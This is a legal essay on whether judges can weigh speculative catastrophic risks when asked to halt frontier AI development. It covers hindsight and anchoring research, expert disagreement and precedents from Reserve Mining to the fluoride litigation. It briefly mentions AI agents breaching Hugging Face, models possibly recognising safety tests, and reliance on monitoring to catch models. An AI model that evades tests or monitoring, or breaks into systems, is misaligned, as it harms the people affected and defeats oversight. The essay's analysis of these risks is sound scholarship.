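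The opening pages of the nonprofits' complaint cite Dario Amodei's 25% figure, which could anchor the San Francisco judge's own estimate. A judge who decided that 25% was far too high might lower it only to 5%, although the same evidence might have suggested 0.5% to someone who had never seen Amodei's figure.

### Before the flood and after it

Most research on how people judge risk in court concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The best-known legal experiment on it is Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), in which 76 Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to actors read about half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river might flood. Employing an operator to prevent this by raising the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood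 would cost $1 million, so the students had to decide whether the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood. They learned that the city had not hired anyone, and had to decide whether it should have, based only on what it knew at the time. Both groups heard practically the same testimony. In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 57% of the jurors found the city liable for not having one. The judge also warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out. The warning had almost no effect (56% of those who heard it found the city liable, against 58% of those who didn't).

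Later experiments found the same pattern in negligence cases, but their subjects were students. In *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), Hastie and Viscusi put a similar question to 95 state judges and 277 members of the public. In their scenario, a safety agency had ordered a railroad to stop running freight trains until it repaired a section of track. One version was set before any accident, and participants decided whether to lift the order. In the other, the trains had kept running, an accident had polluted a river, and participants decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.

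| Participants | Required the precaution beforehand | Held the defendant liable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Students (flood) | 24% | 57% |
| Mock jurors (railroad) | 33% | 67% |
| State judges (railroad) | 15% | 25% |

The judges' verdicts changed much less than the jurors'. But punitive damages require recklessness, which is harder to establish than the need for a precaution, and the judges probably took that rule more seriously than the jurors did. The judges' risk estimates are a fairer measure of hindsight bias, and these were almost twice as high after the accident as before it, as the jurors' were. The findings also call for caution because the judges had signed up for a course in law and economics, and Exxon paid for part of the research. In a published reply, the legal scholar Richard Lempert called the paper's claims about juries and judges "either wrong or unsupported by the evidence".

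A judge who has to decide whether to halt AI development is in the position of the planning committee, not the jury. Hindsight bias about the feared disaster can't affect a decision made before it happens. But the planners may have had a bias of their own. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underestimate whatever has not happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. If judges share it, they will refuse some halts that they ought to order. The railroad experiment is uncomfortable reading in this respect, because 85% of the judges in the version set before the accident would have let the trains run on track that a safety agency wanted repaired. (They didn't know how much damage an accident would do, however, so it's hard to say that they were wrong.)

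The flood experiment doesn't establish that foresight bias exists, because nobody knows the true chance of the invented flood. According to the testimony, the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years, or about 8%, and for a flood, something would also have had to get stuck under the bridge. This suggests the jurors' estimates were too high, not that the planners' were too low. A judge in an AI case has no such long record to consult.

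Hindsight can still affect a case about the future if the evidence includes past incidents. A judge who knows that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face may conclude that any competent company would have foreseen it. The judge would then think OpenAI was more careless than it was, and be less likely to believe its assurances about the next model.

Judges do sometimes resist hindsight bias. Guthrie and colleagues asked some judges whether a police officer had sufficient grounds for a warrant to search a car, and asked others to rule on the same search after it had turned up ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon. In the first group, 24% found the grounds sufficient, compared with 28% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the detailed rules on searches made the judges stop and think. Judges have fewer rules to follow, and much more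 discretion, when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

### Small chances of very large losses

Viscusi (1999) tested almost 100 judges on questions about risk. The judges avoided many of the errors that jurors and the general public make, but they still made systematic mistakes, particularly about events with a small probability and a very large loss. Extinction and the other catastrophes in the AI complaints are events of this kind. Viscusi (2001) compared state judges with almost 500 people eligible for jury duty and again found the judges less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk. The potential jurors also penalized companies for weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. This matters to AI developers because lawyers could find memos in discovery that record such comparisons.

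One of the exceptions to the judges' good performance was ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose size is uncertain. In Hastie and Viscusi's example, most people prefer a 2-in-1,000 chance of harm to a risk that is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000, although the average is the same. In an AI case the uncertainty would be much larger, perhaps from 0.01% to 10%, so an ambiguity-averse judge would lean toward a halt.

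Hastie and Viscusi also review evidence that people overestimate small risks once someone draws attention to them and overreact to new technologies and well-publicized events. These tendencies would also make judges more likely to order a halt, while a foresight bias would make them less likely to. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, so the experiments don't show whether judges would be too cautious about AI or not cautious enough.

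### Two mistakes in real rulings

In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed both experiments and studies of real decisions. They found that legally irrelevant factors influenced judges in both, even though judges presumably take more care over a ruling than over a questionnaire.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court made a widely publicized mistake about science in *Ohio v. EPA*, which paused a federal plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines. The plan limited nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone, but Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion referred five times to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas. The Court had to issue a corrected version. The mistake didn't affect the outcome. The majority ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency because it thought the agency hadn't explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states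 dropped out. Mixing up the two names is a proofreading error that someone could make while understanding the dispute.

The other mistake was more serious. In April 2023 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, suspended the government's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, which had been on the market for more than twenty years. His sources included two studies suggesting that the drug was more dangerous than the Food and Drug Administration had concluded. The publisher, Sage, retracted both in February 2024, saying that the authors had declared no conflicts of interest despite their ties to anti-abortion groups and that outside reviewers had found serious flaws in the methods. The authors rejected the criticism.

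Kacsmaryk couldn't have known that the retractions were coming, and the two studies were only part of his reasoning. But he preferred a small body of contrary research, whose weaknesses he either missed or discounted, to the views of an agency that had followed the drug for decades. The Supreme Court put his order on hold within two weeks. In 2024 it rejected the case because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so the appeal prevented the harm without any higher court settling the science.

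Both rulings came at a preliminary stage, when there is little time to find the flaws in a study. A ruling on Florida's request would come at the same stage. But two well-known mistakes don't show how often judges get science wrong, because nobody has counted the rulings in which they got it right.

### Whether scientists and agency officials do better

By Komesar's reasoning, these results favor agencies only if their staff do better on the same tasks. The closest comparison is with administrative law judges, who hear individual disputes for government agencies. They often specialize in one subject, and their agencies review many of their decisions. When 126 of them, mostly from state and city agencies, took the three-question test that includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, they averaged 1.33 correct answers, a negligible difference from the Florida judges' average of 1.23.

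The administrative law judges were also vulnerable to anchoring. In an invented discrimination case, the victim mentioned a television show about a similar claim. The median award was $50,000 when she said that the person on the show had received $415,300, and $6,250 when she gave no figure. Asking the judges for a written explanation, and warning them that someone would probably review it, didn't noticeably reduce the effect. But most administrative law judges are lawyers, so these results are weak evidence about an agency's scientists.

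People with technical training seem to have an advantage on puzzles. MIT students averaged 2.18 on the same three questions. That advantage doesn't always extend to practical problems. Fewer than 20% of doctors solved a medical version of the barrel problem, about half the success rate of the magistrate judges. The judges' task was somewhat easier, however, because they chose among four ranges while the doctors had to produce a number. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons reviewing operations and in physicians assessing a diagnosis.

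Scientists can misjudge research in their own fields. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical school faculty and research psychologists read short descriptions of flawed studies. The descriptions differed only in how important the topic was, for example heart disease or heartburn. When the topic was important, the scientists were more likely to miss the flaws and to recommend publication. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results, and the reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own views. An AI safety researcher who reviews a study on human extinction could easily make both mistakes, because the topic is very important and most people in the field already have an opinion on it.

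An agency can reduce such errors in ways that a lone judge cannot. Its specialists can check each other's work and learn from how earlier decisions turned out, which a trial judge rarely gets to see. But learning this way requires frequent results, so it doesn't work for catastrophes.

### Choosing between two AI researchers

Even an unbiased judge would have trouble choosing between experts who disagree. Scott Brewer, a philosopher and law professor at Harvard, described the problem in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). Courts call experts because judges lack the knowledge to evaluate the science themselves, so a judge can't resolve the disagreement by evaluating the experts' arguments. Both experts usually have good credentials, and deciding whose are more relevant also takes some knowledge of the field. A confident manner is weak evidence, since experts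 who testify often get good at it. Brewer concluded that a non-expert's choice is often arbitrary even when it appears reasoned, and that this is unfair to the losing party. He thought that whoever decides such a case should have enough scientific training to understand the dispute.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was less pessimistic. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he agreed that laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical claims, but listed five kinds of evidence they can use: how well each expert responds to the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. He thought these could sometimes justify trusting one expert over another.

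Suppose two AI researchers testify about a proposed halt. Lee puts the chance of a catastrophe without it at 10%, and Novak puts it at 0.01%. Cross-examination would show the judge how each handles objections. If Novak kept avoiding a question about the Hugging Face breach, the judge could reasonably count that against her without understanding the code. But the better debater isn't always right, and on a subject with so little settled science, both researchers could probably give a plausible answer to every objection.

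Their credentials might not help the judge choose between them either. Both could have doctorates and well-known papers on machine learning, but no degree or license certifies that someone can predict whether AI will escape human control. Their interests might be easier to compare. If Novak owned shares in an AI company, the judge would discount her optimism. Lee might work for a nonprofit whose donors are worried about AI, and people who are already worried are more likely to take such a job. A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's own interests, and the plaintiffs can argue that warnings from insiders such as Paul Christiano do. A company might reply that describing AI as enormously powerful also attracts investors.

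The judge could then ask how many other researchers agree with each of them, perhaps by looking at surveys of the field. Goldman warned that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that people reached their views independently. The 1,300 employees who signed the open letter know much more about AI than a judge does, but many have read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues. Their signatures are evidence, though weaker than 1,300 separate investigations would be.

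Goldman thought track record might be the most useful evidence, because a layperson can often check a prediction afterwards. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day. The judge could look up what Lee and Novak had predicted about AI, for example whether they expected agents to carry out cyberattacks by 2026. If one of them had been right much more often, that would be a good reason to take that person's forecasts of AI's abilities more seriously. It would be a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of catastrophe, which also depends on how people, companies and governments respond.

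No one can directly check a forecast of catastrophe in time to use it, either. If Lee put the chance of disaster at 10% for each of a series of separate risks, about thirty would have to pass without a disaster before Lee's estimates began to look clearly wrong.

Goldman's evidence might therefore justify a judge in trusting Novak more than Lee, which is more than Brewer thought likely. But knowing which expert to trust more isn't enough to decide the case. In the invented example of a $50 billion halt, the order was worth making if the worried expert had at least about a one-in-ten chance of being right. The judge would have to know whether Lee's chance was closer to one in five or one in twenty, and nothing on Goldman's list is precise enough to show which.

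## What judges did in earlier cases brought before harm was proved

Courts have ruled on feared harms without a reliable estimate of their probability. In five cases, plaintiffs asked judges to act against mine waste, a chemical landfill, engineered bacteria, a particle collider and fluoride in tap water. The first case dates from the 1970s, and the last is still unfinished. None of the plaintiffs could prove that the harm they feared most had happened.

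### Fibers in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972, at first over ordinary water pollution. In 1973 Phil Cook, a chemist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found microscopic fibers in Duluth's drinking water, which came from the lake almost unfiltered, according to The Environment Report's *Historic Court Case Still Affecting Polluters*. The fibers resembled a kind of asbestos that causes cancer in workers who inhale it, and the case became a dispute about public health.

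The trial lasted 139 days, with more than 100 witnesses and 1,600 exhibits (*Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, 8th Cir. 1975). The experts disagreed about whether the fibers were asbestos and how far they traveled in the lake. Nobody knew whether swallowing them was dangerous, because the known cancers came from inhaling much larger amounts at work. The trial judge, Miles Lord, appointed his own experts to help him weigh the testimony and to supervise studies of the air, the water and tissue from Duluth residents who had died. (Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now covers such appointments.) The tissue was practically free of the fibers. One of Lord's experts, the Mayo Clinic pathologist Arnold Brown, testified that as a scientist he couldn't predict extra cancers from the evidence, but that as a physician he didn't want a human carcinogen in the environment.

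In April 1974 Lord ordered the company to stop immediately, which meant closing a plant that employed about 3,000 people and, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, produced 12% of the country's iron ore. An appeals panel soon suspended the order because the plaintiffs had not shown a demonstrable hazard. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described this as rejecting a popular argument that once plaintiffs have made a plausible case that something is dangerous, the company should have to prove it safe, because the company has better access to the information. Such a rule would greatly help the plaintiffs in the AI suits.

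The full appeals court took a different view in March 1975. It agreed that nobody had shown any harm to health so far and that the danger was not imminent, and it conceded that it couldn't call future harm more likely than not. But it found that the fibers raised a reasonable medical concern, and that this was enough to justify an order. The court allowed the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close the plant. It required the company to reduce its dust sooner, because the evidence about the air was more worrying than the evidence about the water.

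The two appeals rulings rested on largely the same evidence and differed mainly in how much certainty the judges demanded. The court still didn't treat concern as proof. In October 1976 it upheld fines against the company because its waste had discolored the lake, but refused to equate medical concern with the "material adverse effects" that the company's permit prohibited (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Reserve Mining Co*, 1976). The appeals court had removed Lord from the case that January for bias and for deliberately disregarding its earlier decision (Environmental Law Reporter, *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord*, 1976).

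The "reasonable time" came to about five years. The company and the state argued about where to put the waste, and the final deadline to stop dumping it in the lake was 15 April 1980, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*. At the old rate, the company could dump another 120 million tons after the 1975 ruling. Such a delay may be tolerable when a danger grows slowly, but an order that gave an AI developer five years to comply would be almost useless against the danger Florida describes.

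Epidemiologists later tracked cancer rates in Duluth and found no clear increase attributable to the water. This doesn't prove that the court was wrong, because the city began filtering its water within a few years, so residents' exposure was short. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found unusually high rates of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, among the state's iron ore workers, but they couldn't separate the effect of ore dust from that of commercial asbestos in the plants.

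### A landfill over an old coal mine

In 1976 a subsidiary of SCA Services opened a landfill for highly toxic waste in Wilsonville, a village in Illinois, with a permit from the state's environmental agency. The site lay over an abandoned coal mine. The village sued, and its experts predicted that the ground would sink, crack the clay around the trenches and let chemicals into the groundwater. They also warned that rainwater might fill the trenches until they overflowed, and that some of the chemicals might react explosively. The company's experts replied that any sinking would be negligible and that the clay would hold the waste.

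After a trial of 104 days, the judge ordered the company to close the landfill, dig up the waste and remove it. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wilsonville, Village of v. SCA Servs., Inc* (1981). The court thought it highly probable that the site would cause serious harm, and said that judges don't have to wait for such harm to occur. It upheld the order even though the site had a permit. The state agency had relied on data the company had collected, and the court thought the trial had shown those data to be inaccurate. An agency that regulates AI would face the same problem if it depended on developers' own tests.

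One of the judges, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but thought the standard was too strict. He wrote that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a court should require before it acts. This is close to the arithmetic of the $50 billion halt. Ryan didn't say how low the probability could go, so a plaintiff who feared human extinction could use his rule to justify an order on very little evidence.

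Wilsonville is the clearest success among the five. In 1982 monitoring wells at the site showed chemicals moving through the ground 100 to 1,000 times faster than the designers had predicted. Geologists at the Illinois State Geological Survey attributed much of the difference to fine cracks in the clayey soil, which laboratory tests on small samples had missed. The village's experts were right that the site would leak, but their explanation was only partly right because they had talked more about the mine than the cracks.

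### Engineered bacteria in a potato field

Some bacteria help frost form on plants, because a protein on their surface gives ice crystals a place to start. In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, removed the gene for this protein and planned to spray the altered bacteria on a small plot of potatoes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which supervised this kind of research, approved the test on the advice of an expert committee. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued to stop it. Critics feared that the altered bacteria would spread and displace the natural ones, and that this might damage other plants or even reduce rainfall, since the natural bacteria may also help rain form.

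The foundation didn't have to prove any of this. It argued that NIH had violated the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they do or approve. A federal judge blocked the test in 1984. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that part of the order, mainly because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might travel beyond the plot. NIH's own earlier rules had banned all releases of engineered organisms, which made it hard for the agency to argue that the question was trivial. But the appeals court lifted a second part of the order, which had stopped NIH from approving any other releases.

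A judge can do this kind of review well without much science. The court didn't need to know how far the bacteria would travel, only that NIH had scarcely discussed it. The weakness is that a thorough report on a dangerous experiment would pass, while a careless report on a harmless one would fail. The second may be what happened here. When scientists finally ran such tests in California in 1987, the treated plants suffered less frost damage and monitors found few of the bacteria outside the plots. (Such small tests couldn't settle what would happen to rainfall if farmers everywhere used them.)

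The case is of limited use against AI companies because NEPA applies to federal agencies. If a private company can train a model without federal approval, there is no official review for a judge to find inadequate.

### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). The collider, a 17-mile ring beneath the French-Swiss border, was about to start colliding protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. The plaintiffs feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, has immunity from lawsuits in both host countries, so Wagner and Sancho also sued the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider.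 They argued that NEPA required an environmental study.

The scientific dispute in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) never reached trial. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the American contribution to the Large Hadron Collider was too small a part of the project for the National Environmental Policy Act to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

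Wagner appealed, and lost on standing in August 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the court's reasoning. A plaintiff must show a "credible threat of harm", and Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", which the judges dismissed as speculative fear. They added that the United States didn't control the collider, so an order against the United States would not help. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists that included two Nobel laureates, had argued that the country supplied only 10% of the money and that withdrawing it would not stop the project. Florida has a similar problem, since stopping OpenAI would not stop its competitors.

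Calling a threat "not credible" is a judgment about the danger. Standing is supposed to be a preliminary question, but in deciding it here, the judges made a rough assessment of the science without hearing any witnesses.

The collider later ran at close to its full energy for years without disaster. That doesn't rule out all the feared scenarios, because in some of them a small black hole would grow inside the Earth for a long time before anyone noticed. White dwarfs, which are dense stars, provide better evidence of safety. Cosmic rays have been striking them for billions of years at energies above the collider's. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars should have disappeared, and they haven't.

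### Johnson's four checks

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, thought a judge could have assessed the danger if the case had gone to trial. He admitted that after long study he could follow much of the physics but couldn't say who was right, and he expected most judges to be in the same position.

He first shows that courts can act on small risks. In a 1946 case, a coal company's mining threatened to send part of a Kentucky mountainside onto a railroad. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train. The appeals court reversed the decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that would justify an order against almost anything, so a court following it would still need some way to separate real risks from imaginary ones.

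Johnson argues that cost-benefit analysis doesn't provide one. His example is a calculation by Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, about an earlier collider on Long Island. Posner assumed $250 million a year in benefits, a one-in-10-million annual chance of disaster and a value of $50,000 per human life (because people demand little money for accepting tiny risks). He found that the collider would lose $100 million overall. Johnson changed the benefits to $350 million and the value of a life to $35,000, guesses he considered no worse than Posner's, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out a step in which Posner doubled the total to allow for future generations. With that step the gain is about $950 million, so his changes still turn the loss into a large gain.

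Johnson proposes instead that the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion, much as an accident board might study a space program's management as well as the broken part. He suggests four checks.

A judge can first ask whether the underlying theory could be wrong, by looking at how long it has stood and how often the safety argument has changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider of the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, new theories implied that the Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003 the safety argument was that any black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a leading expert questioned whether they would. The argument from white dwarfs dates from 2008, and Johnson didn't think an argument that new deserved complete confidence.

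The second check is for ordinary mistakes in the work. Before a nuclear test in 1954, American scientists ignored a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. The collider's safety argument relied on eight white dwarfs, and the data on five of them came from a single paper.

The third is whether the people involved could have fooled themselves. Johnson suggests looking for pressure to meet a schedule, contempt for outsiders and fear of speaking up, and notes that one CERN physicist called the critics "nuts". The fourth is self-interest, since every author of the two main papers on black holes had ties to CERN. Johnson writes that there would have been a scandal if a drug company had tried to sell a medicine on the word of its own employees.

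Scientists with a stake in an experiment may also have a different idea of what counts as safe. Four physicists who reviewed the Long Island collider at first said that a risk below 1 in 5,000, calculated under one set of assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error". That is a value judgment, which a judge is entitled to disagree with.

Johnson thought CERN did badly on these checks, but he also thought disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. He wanted a judge to decide after seeing documents and hearing witnesses.

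### Trying the checks on an AI company's safety report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of whether judges can assess the dangers of frontier AI before harm occurs. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, so a judge might be tempted not to examine the question further.

Johnson's first check gives reason for doubt, because the science of loss-of-control risk is much less developed than particle physics was in 2008. The judge could ask the company for every safety argument it had used for earlier models and why it had abandoned any of them. If the company once said that its models were too weak to do serious harm, and now says that its monitoring would catch them, the judge would know that the first argument no longer held and could ask what would make the second fail.

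For the second check, the judge could count how many independent findings support the conclusion. If most of them come from tests in which the model might have recognized that it was being tested, they share a weakness, just as five of the white dwarfs shared a source. The third check would depend on discovery, in which staff could say under oath whether anyone had objected to the report, what happened to the objection, and whether a release date was approaching. Because the subject is so unsettled, a judge ought to be worried if the record shows no dissent.

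Anthropic does better than CERN did on the fourth. Its employees wrote the report, and many of them presumably own shares, but an outside organization, METR, examined parts of it. Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. The judge should also ask what "low" means. If it means one in 10,000 a year, the company and the public might reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable.

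After all this, the judge would know how far to trust the report but not how dangerous the models are. Johnson borrows a formula from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, that shows what is missing:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(argument sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(argument flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a company's safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the company reported. If it is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Johnson's checks help the judge estimate the chance of a flaw, but not the chance of catastrophe if there is one, which experts would still disagree about.

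Johnson sometimes writes as if this number didn't matter. He cites a study that found about 6 in 100,000 medical papers were retracted, and calls such an error rate "significant" when the planet is at stake. But even if the argument about white dwarfs had been wrong, disaster would still have required several unlikely things to be true about physics.

His method would also count against nearly every ambitious new technology, dangerous or not, because the theory behind it is usually recent, the people who understand it usually work on it, and the arguments are usually complicated. Johnson worried that if judges stopped whatever they couldn't understand, they would become "marionettes" of frivolous objectors. A fair judge would apply the same checks to the plaintiffs' experts, whose forecasts of catastrophe rest on the same new science.

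The checks would be most useful for deciding what to order. A judge who found that nobody independent had seen the key evidence could require an outside review without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is. The court in the bacteria case in effect required such a review.

### Fluoride, decided twice and due for a third time

The most recent of the five cases comes closest to what critics of courts fear, a single judge deciding a contested question of public health. In 2016 Food & Water Watch and other groups asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water because they believed it lowered children's IQ. The agency refused, and the groups sued in San Francisco. Judges normally defer to an agency on such a question, but the Toxic Substances Control Act lets a court decide this kind of petition afresh. Judge Edward Chen held a bench trial in 2020.

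Chen then put the case on hold for a year and a half to wait for better science. The National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, was finishing a long review of fluoride and the brain. He later held a second trial. The program's final report, published in August 2024, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per liter was associated with lower IQ in children. American cities add fluoride to a level of 0.7 milligrams per liter.

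In September 2024 Chen ruled for the plaintiffs. He found that fluoridated water posed an unreasonable risk, but wrote that he was not finding with certainty that it injures people. To decide despite uncertain studies, he used the EPA's own approach to other chemicals, in which the agency normally looks for a tenfold margin between the level that causes harm and the level people are exposed to. If harm begins at 1.5 milligrams, that margin would allow only 0.15, so 0.7 is too close even if it has never hurt anyone. Chen ordered the EPA to respond to the risk but let the agency choose how.

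*Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case* (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EPA appealed under President Biden and continued the appeal under President Trump, on legal rather than scientific grounds. The agency won on 21 May 2026, when three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that Chen had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". Both sides had agreed not to use the toxicology program's report at the first trial, and after the delay both had asked him to decide on the evidence he already had, but he insisted on seeing the report. American judges are supposed to rely on the parties to present the facts, and the appeals court thought he had gone "well beyond the pale".

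The appeals court didn't say whether fluoridation is dangerous, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* emphasizes. It sent the case back to Chen, who must reconsider whether the plaintiffs have standing and rule using only the evidence from the first trial. On 4 August, Food & Water Watch (2026) and the other plaintiffs asked Justice Elena Kagan for more time to petition the Supreme Court. Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, Chen will have to decide the case without the evidence he considered most important.

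A judge in an AI case could easily make the same choice to wait for a major new study. The field changes every few months, so waiting would seem sensible, and a scientist would probably do it. But a federal judge who waits now risks reversal if the parties want a decision on the existing record. The Ninth Circuit's decision isn't binding precedent, and the two AI suits are in state courts, but the decision applies a principle that the Supreme Court endorsed in 2020.

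Scientists still disagree about whether fluoride is harmful at 0.7 milligrams. The EPA is separately assessing its toxicity under another law. According to ADA News' *ADA calls for deliberative approach in EPA fluoride review*, the American Dental Association believes Chen's ruling was one reason the agency sped up that work, and it has asked the EPA to include several recent studies. The ruling may have influenced the agency even though it no longer stands.

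### How much five cases can prove

Only three of the five courts assessed the danger itself.

| Case | What the court decided | Order | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Mining | The fibers were a potential threat to health | Stop within a reasonable time | No clear rise in cancer from the water |
| Wilsonville | Serious harm was highly probable | Close the site and remove the waste | Chemicals were leaking much faster than predicted |
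| Heckler | The agency's review was inadequate | Block one field test | Similar tests caused no known harm |
| Sancho | The law on environmental reviews did not apply, and the plaintiff lacked standing | None | No sign of a disaster |
| Fluoride | The risk was unreasonable | The EPA must respond (later overturned) | Still disputed |

In those three cases, everyone knew that the substance was harmful in large enough amounts. Asbestos had killed workers, the landfill held known poisons, and even the EPA's side accepted that too much fluoride is bad for people. The judges could extrapolate from that known harm when deciding whether a smaller or merely possible exposure was also dangerous. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and cause a catastrophe at any scale, so a judge in San Francisco or Florida would have to extrapolate from incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which differ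 from the feared disaster in kind as well as size.

The three courts also each heard weeks or months of testimony before finding a danger, while Florida wants a temporary order near the start of its case. None of them tried to stop the development of a whole technology. The trial judges' broadest order, Lord's immediate shutdown of the plant, lasted only until the appeals court suspended it. Reserve Mining and Wilsonville do help Florida in one respect, because both involved claims of public nuisance, the doctrine Florida relies on, and both courts acted before anyone had proved an injury to health.

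These cases provide very little evidence of how accurately judges assess danger. Wilsonville is the only one in which later events clearly supported the judges, and even three correct rulings out of three would be weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce that result one time in eight. Lawyers also remember these cases because they were unusual. A fair test would need a list of every suit over an unproven danger, including the long series of climate change suits and those in which a judge refused to act and people were later hurt, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

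A longer list might not settle the matter either, because a judge can be right to act on a small risk of a very large harm even if the harm would never have come. If courts acted only on dangers with a 5% chance of occurring, and estimated each risk perfectly, about 19 of every 20 orders would stop something that would have turned out harmless.

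## Screening expert forecasts of danger

The company's lawyers will usually ask the judge to exclude an expert who forecasts catastrophe, so the judge may never weigh the forecast. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs such requests in federal court. The two AI suits are in state courts, which have their own rules, but federal decisions have influenced both states. In March 2026 a federal judge had to decide whether a jury could hear that AI might cause human extinction.

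### From general acceptance to reliability

For most of the twentieth century, judges mainly asked whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court excluded the results of an early lie detector. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, a judge could apply the test more or less by counting how many scientists accepted the method.

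The Supreme Court dropped that approach in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of published data, and the trial judge excluded their testimony because the field didn't generally accept those methods as proof of cause. The justices held that judges must decide for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant, a duty known as gatekeeping. They suggested several factors to consider, none of them decisive, including whether the technique can be tested, its error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether there are standards for its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

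Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that this would turn trial judges into "amateur scientists".

When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the judges added a test of whether the experts' views came from research they were doing anyway or from work they did in order to testify. The Bendectin experts had done theirs for the lawsuits, and the families lost again. The test should help AI safety researchers, because most of those who warn about AI had been publishing their arguments for years before anyone sued.

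In *GE v Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether experts' data supported their conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study of infant mice, but the mice had been injected with massive doses and had developed a different cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In two, the researchers were unwilling to suggest a link. The third concerned a type of mineral oil, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. Reviewing studies is a respectable method, but the Court found an "analytical gap" between these studies and the experts' conclusion, filled only by the experts' own say-so (in Latin, *ipse dixit*).

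*Joiner* also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same AI expert, and both might survive an appeal.

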